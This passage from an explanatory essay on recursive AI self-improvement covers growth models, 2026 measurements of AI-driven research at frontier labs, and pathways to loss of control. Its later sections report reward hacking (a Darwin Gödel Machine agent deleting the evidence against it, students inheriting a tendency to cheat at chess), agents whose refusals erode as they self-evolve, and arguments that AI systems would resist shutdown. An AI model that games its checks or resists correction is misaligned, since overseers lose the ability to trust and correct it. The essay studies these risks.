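The acceleration could also be uneven across fields. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, and a computer can check much of that work automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in programming, mathematics and similar fields than across the whole economy. It could also be brief, because if AI speeds up only one of two necessary steps in training a model, the other soon takes up nearly all the time.

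All these models hold the number of chips fixed for simplicity. This is unrealistic and understates acceleration, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Factories and power plants take years to build, so this second loop is slower, but it could keep progress going after the software loop weakens.

Ideas also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how much an improvement adds to later research relative to how much harder the next improvement becomes, and when it is above 1, improvements multiply. Suppose each advance at a company leads to 0.7 further advances of the same size there and 0.4 at its only rival, and the rival's advances do the same in return. Neither company's loop would sustain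 itself alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Hanson's point that ideas leak therefore counts against one company pulling far ahead of the rest, but in favor of the whole industry speeding up.

Burtsev's model also includes the time it takes for an improvement to result in a better system. This delay doesn't affect whether improvements multiply, but it limits how fast they can. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds.

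### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

The growth equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately speeds up work on the next one. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because a company has to design, train and deploy a model before using it to help develop the next. Ord shows that this delay makes a mathematical singularity much harder to reach.

Suppose that each round takes a year and squares the system's capability, starting from 2. Over five rounds, capability rises to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of years, because there have been only finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a day.

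A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n* and *A*ₙ the capability after it. Ord's theorem states that *A* reaches infinity at a finite time if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and *A*ₙ grows without bound

For a singularity to occur, the generation times must add up to a finite total, so it isn't enough for them to shrink towards zero. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years. Those of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

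Neither condition can make up for the other. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shrink as 1/*n* and each one multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*, but *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, the rounds shrink only slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, and round *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*, yet this is enough for a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends far more on how quickly each system follows the last than on how much better it is, although most discussions of an intelligence explosion concentrate on the size of the improvement.

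Ray Solomonoff described the classic case in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's version. In it, AIs that do research speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last: two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because it takes at least that long to make and install new chips.

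| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

The two cases are identical for the first 3 years and 9 months, so nobody watching only the speed of the computers during that time could tell which case they were in. After that, one goes to infinity and the other settles into four doublings a year, which is very fast but ordinary exponential growth.

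Training a new model takes time too. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. But the fiftieth run would take about eight hours and the hundredth less than three minutes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the rounds indefinitely. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, are already short, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. This fits the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, which levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

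In the scenario Ord considers most likely, progress goes through four stages. It starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. It then accelerates as AI takes over the research and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off as the software approaches some limit.

The theorem suggests a way to check the forecasts by Davidson and Houlden, though it doesn't refute them, because they include a limit on software and never reach infinity. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Fitting ten years of progress into one would therefore mean a 10-billion-fold increase. If each new model takes three months to train and must be finished before it can help with the next,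 there are four rounds in a year, and each would have to bring a 300-fold improvement. With two-week rounds, an improvement of about 2.4-fold per round would be enough. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Ruling out a mathematical singularity does little to show that AI would be safe. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as with human researchers alone. Progress would follow a curve of the same shape, without a singularity, but a three-month lead over a rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem with one generation of models before the next arrived, unless AI sped up their work as well. Solomonoff's example with a three-month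 minimum is more extreme, because computer speed eventually grows 16-fold every year.

### What the measure hides

Whether progress looks explosive also depends on what *A* stands for. The progress of chess programs, for example, looks slower in rating points than in odds of winning. AI progress that is faster than exponential on one scale can be only exponential on the logarithm of that scale. Most such changes of scale can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

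Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system attempts one-hour tasks and people measure how long it works, on average, before it fails. If it fails at one task in 10, the average is about 10 hours. If it fails at one in 1,000, the average is about 1,000 hours, and if it never fails, the average is infinite. This would appear on a graph as a singularity, but the share of tasks completed would only have risen from 99.9% to 100%, and the system might be no better at anything else.

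Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, which are mostly routine computer work. A model could achieve that and still learn slowly from experience or lack original ideas. Efficiency has a similar problem as a measure, because even unlimited compute might not make current methods good at work that no program can score.

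No measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is or isn't coming, because later rounds can always turn out differently. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of one, but if the pattern continued, *A* would never become infinite in a finite time. Ord still counts an accelerating loop as some evidence for an explosion. But current measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect small differences near the threshold, which lead to completely different futures.

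## How much AI research was done by AI in 2026

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much AI already adds to AI research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures on this, and Anthropic let METR examine its company records for eleven weeks.

### Code and self-reported productivity

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before it released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

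Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times the code implies for research as a whole. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he found that the gain in a researcher's effective output was more than twofold in all the standard economic models he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on his assumption about the code, because if Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the real increase is fourfold, not eightfold.

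Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI help but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

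AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so Claude did not save it four years of work.

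Some of the help is clearly valuable, though. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part, and the next levels cover assistance and collaboration. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it needs no people.

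By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned each one a level.

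So Claude did most of the rating of its own role. Its ratings could be wrong even if it was unbiased, because written records omit details such as how long a researcher thought about a problem before typing a request.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also less dramatic than it looks, because the index measures how much work has crossed a single threshold on the scale. If many kinds of task were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them past it at about the same time.

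The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads now took no time at all and the rest took as long as ever, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time.

Anthropic published figures on supervision along with the index. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked over 20,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of those reach a person. Software has therefore replaced human approval, the fifth of the six inputs, for most individual actions, though people still set the goals and pay for the compute.

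### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI instead measures the share of research tasks that its agents complete unaided. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

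A success rate of 46% is more useful than it was at 23%, by more than the doubling suggests. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is worthless, so the person then has to do the whole task. The half hour is invented, but it shows how the gain depends on the success rate:

| Success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
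| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% (research tasks in March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 25% (code that serves models) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |
| 46% (research tasks in October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

At 23%, the agent saves only a little time. At 46%, it saves about five times as much. But if checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would waste time even at 46%, which is one reason tasks with automatic checks benefit first.

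OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail at, so the agents would do worse on research tasks in general. But researchers also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would mean the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies' figures about themselves are hard to check, so the year's most important evidence came from METR's visit to Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had access from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks,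 training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

They looked mainly at Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
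| Other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

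Unreleased models matter to the result. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not try these models itself and worked from Anthropic's records of them.

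METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, that means Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR attributes a larger share of the initial pickup in late 2025 to other causes.

Almost nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason for secrecy if the information is as useful as METR's conclusions suggest. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that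 both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

METR also disclosed that, partway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions.

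The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasizes METR's separate finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

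### Another explanation for the faster pace

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a good objection to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, but this may simply be because Anthropic started to benefit from a kind of training that had helped OpenAI a year or so earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, a change of about the same size. This is usually explained by OpenAI's start of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

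This would also help explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes other developers' models. If each company doubled its pace once, at a different time, the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice.

Anthropic has kept up its faster pace for a year, but this doesn't show that AI caused it rather than a new training method. OpenAI's models also stayed on their faster path after 2024, so the boost from a new method need not be temporary. METR's researchers accept that other factors contributed in late 2025, but they judge that AI is now the main cause. Their judgment deserves some weight because they saw data that nostalgebraist did not, though the public evidence is consistent with either explanation.

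Benchmark scores alone also can't show that the loop is compounding. METR's main estimate compares the average pace of progress before and after October 2025. If each improvement were adding more to the next, the pace should have kept rising during the past year. In the public data, nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line before the pace changed and a steeper one after, though the data are too sparse and noisy to rule out a gentle curve.

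METR measured the progress of a whole company, including its people, agents and chips, so Salvaggio's question about the "self" in self-improvement applies here. If METR is right, Anthropic got better at improving Claude with a large part of the help coming from Claude.

### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about ten times.

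First, Cotra treats AI capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. Training compute hasn't been growing any faster, so software has to account for all the extra progress. For total progress to double, software must improve three times as fast as before if it used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

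Second, better software comes from both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula where research output is the square root of labor times compute. With no extra compute, doubling the output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. This is the assumption that affects the answer most:

| Weight of labor in research | Labor needed for software progress 2 times as fast | Labor needed for 3 times as fast |
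| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could keep its pace steady by hiring and buying chips. To stay at double the pace for many months, its labor must grow faster than hiring allows, and AI has to supply the difference. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of 4 to 9 times to about 10 times, and says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

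Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration however many people it hired.

She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. This is weak confirmation, because Redwood Research had already found the staff's earlier estimate of four times hard to believe, and people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Her argument fails if nostalgebraist is right, because every step after the first depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, and a better training method can speed up progress without any increase in labor.

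Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI helping researchers produce still better AI sooner. She says a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability keeps adding more to research than diminishing returns take away, which the mathematical models leave open.

Cunningham and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In July they calculated that it would have done so if Anthropic's models had made the company's research about ten times as productive since February 2025. Cotra's figure of ten applies to labor alone, and by her own formula ten times the labor produces only about three times the research. The threshold has also risen since July, because it rises as Anthropic's models improve.

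After METR's assessment, Tom Davidson, who had earlier modeled a software intelligence explosion, expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A moderate rise in capability seems to have added a great deal of research labor, which strengthens the first link of the loop, from capability to labor. The next link, from labor to research output, is less certain. Research has already sped up about twofold without running out of compute for experiments, so Davidson rejects the strictest claims about bottlenecks. But compute could still become the limit a little later, which he always thought was more likely.

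### Choosing what to work on

Nearly all of these measurements concern tasks where success is clearly defined. Researchers also have to decide which problems matter, which results to believe and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic considers this kind of judgment the main advantage its researchers still have over Claude.

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment using real sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

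These moments were chosen because the human had done badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than a researcher. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's choice was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five were a wrong turn (a figure assumed for illustration), a model that made every decision would improve on the researcher's choice about 29% of the time. A model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell which suggestions to accept.

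METR found a larger gap on more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests of AI models with much longer tasks and with some that depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of the job of METR's own staff. The staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that a computer can check, their progress remained exponential.

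AI may not need good judgment to speed up research a lot. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that, each researcher can direct far more work. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, thinks that loops of this kind bring small gains. He and Anthropic could both be right, since many small gains in quick succession add up to fast progress. Consistent with this, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although the company's researchers saw "signs of life".

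In August and September 2025, before the 2026 figures were available, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come, and those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also work for businesses whose value depends on rapid progress. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, and METR's estimate already depends partly on models the public can't use.

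### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models are improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

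In a February report, Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was too small, badly framed and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially without automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

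By August, the main issue was partial automation. In its public report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

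In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

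The available measurements can't settle this. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below the threshold of 2. If only AI's share of the acceleration counts, METR's guess of 80% reduces a doubling to 1.8. An exact measurement matters less, though, because the wording only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling plausibly due to AI. A company whose best estimate is just under 2 and whose models keep improving would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect one.

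### The calls to slow down

In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause work on the most advanced AI, so that safety research and institutions could keep up. It expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It saw little benefit in stopping alone, because that would mostly change which company was in front.

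Verification is the hard part of a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union verified a ban on a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that its components have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms control agreements took decades to develop, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

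On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as the main force behind recent advances and warned that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He defined the term as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a much broader definition than the one in Anthropic's June essay, which required full autonomy.

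Amodei also wanted leading companies to host outside evaluators, and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea of giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. METR was already working inside Anthropic when the essay appeared. Its access ended almost seven weeks later, and it concluded that Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as before.

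## From faster improvement to loss of control

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but Anthropic can still switch them off. People who expect fast self-improvement to end in loss of control mostly think it could happen in one of three ways. Human oversight could fail to keep up. A flaw in one model could pass to the models it helps to build. Or a system could resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.

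### Oversight that falls behind

OpenAI and Anthropic intend AIs to do most of the work of developing better AIs, while people read the results and check that the AIs are still on task. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that people don't have enough attention to monitor so many agents. She imagines a head of research who receives each new report before finishing the last. In this scenario, the reports cover work that no human expert follows, and an AI that nobody fully trusts writes the summaries.

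People might keep the right to approve each step but lose the ability to use that right well. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labeled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems, so he doubts that people would overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. In the most extreme case he considers, asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

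Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and spends six weeks testing it for safety. If research becomes ten times faster, a new model is ready every 18 days, and testing one takes longer than building the next. The company could shorten the tests or have AIs run them. It could also wait for the tests to finish, which would slow development but keep people in charge. People therefore lose oversight because of speed only if someone decides not to wait, though a company with a rival close behind has a strong reason to make that choice.

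### Flaws that pass to successors

Models that write training data for other models may pass on their faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything else, they trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students of a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time in one test, compared with under 1% for control models.

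This can happen because the teacher and the student start with the same weights. The changes that make the teacher favor owls also slightly alter which numbers it writes, and training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction. A person reading the numbers would see nothing about owls. In the original experiments, the effect mostly did not pass between different models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which it did, when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

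Other researchers have confirmed the effect, but its strength varies widely. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had a model that favored Donald Trump generate numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Another company's model showed almost no effect with any trait.

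In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) regard subliminal learning as fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. If large models behave the same way, developers could avoid much of the problem by training all the weights.

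More worrying traits than a love of owls can also pass from a teacher model to its student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chess game that a model could win only by cheating. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students of teachers without the tendency did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

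For recursive self-improvement, it matters what happens over many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the owl experiment ten times in a row, training a fresh copy of the same model on each generation's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the next generation in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. These figures come from only three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

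When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the trait. A safety test run under slightly different conditions from normal use could miss an inherited flaw in the same way.

A flaw passed from one generation of models to the next grows only if each generation passes on more of it than it received. If it loses a tenth of its strength each time, it fades. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested for such growth in seven traits, including flattery and misalignment, by repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output. The traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 runs, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12, and growth usually made the writing less coherent.

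The exception was training that taught a model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the last round's weights, but mostly did not when each round started afresh. This result is fairly reassuring for a company that builds each successor from scratch, but less so for one that keeps updating the same model using feedback on its answers.

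None of these experiments tests the more ordinary ways a model could inherit a flaw. A model that sets its successor's training problems or grades the successor's answers could pass on its blind spots even if the successor had a completely different design.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can also pick up new flaws while it improves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their own models, memories, tools or ways of working. One coding agent summarized lessons from its past programming tasks and used them in later ones. After it started doing this, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

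In another test, a customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating from its evaluator, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed, although nobody had attacked it or given it malicious data.

Self-training had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested the Absolute Zero models, which had learned from programming problems they set themselves, and found that all of them were less safe than the models they were built from. When the researchers repeated the training, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training at the end restored only a little of the lost safety.

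Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents based on seven models build up memories only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests in all three tests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a web-browsing test.

| Model | Before learning from harmless tasks | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
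| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% |

The memories only covered how to finish a task, so they pushed the agents toward acting and gave them no examples of when to refuse. The researchers checked this by replacing the memories with equally long general instructions, which brought the rate for GPT-4o back to 38%. Adding memories of refusals also helped, but then the agents refused harmless requests too. Part of the apparent decline in safety was a gain in ability. In up to 39% of the cases the researchers examined, depending on the model and test, the memories had mainly fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from completing the harmful task.

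*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating personal assistants with otherwise identical ones that could not update. In all but one comparison, the self-updating assistants completed more tasks, but they also failed safety tests that the non-updating versions passed, for example by disclosing private information to the wrong person. The researchers searched for tasks that would produce such failures, so the results don't show how common these failures are.

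An agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests is still under its user's control, but these experiments matter to the singularity argument because they show that a safe system doesn't automatically stay safe as it improves. A process that selects for finished tasks can weaken anything it doesn't measure. The same kind of selection favored the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that got a perfect score by removing the evidence against it. Simple precautions help somewhat. When Shao's team told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

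### Systems that resist correction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, because these things make almost any goal easier to achieve. Even a chess-playing robot, he thought, would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. If the robot can work out that being switched off would leave the coffee unfetched, it has a reason to resist, even if it has no fear of death.

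Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine thinks that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 10. It can act, switch itself off, or let the user decide:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
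- Letting the user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, if the user stops the plan exactly when it is bad.

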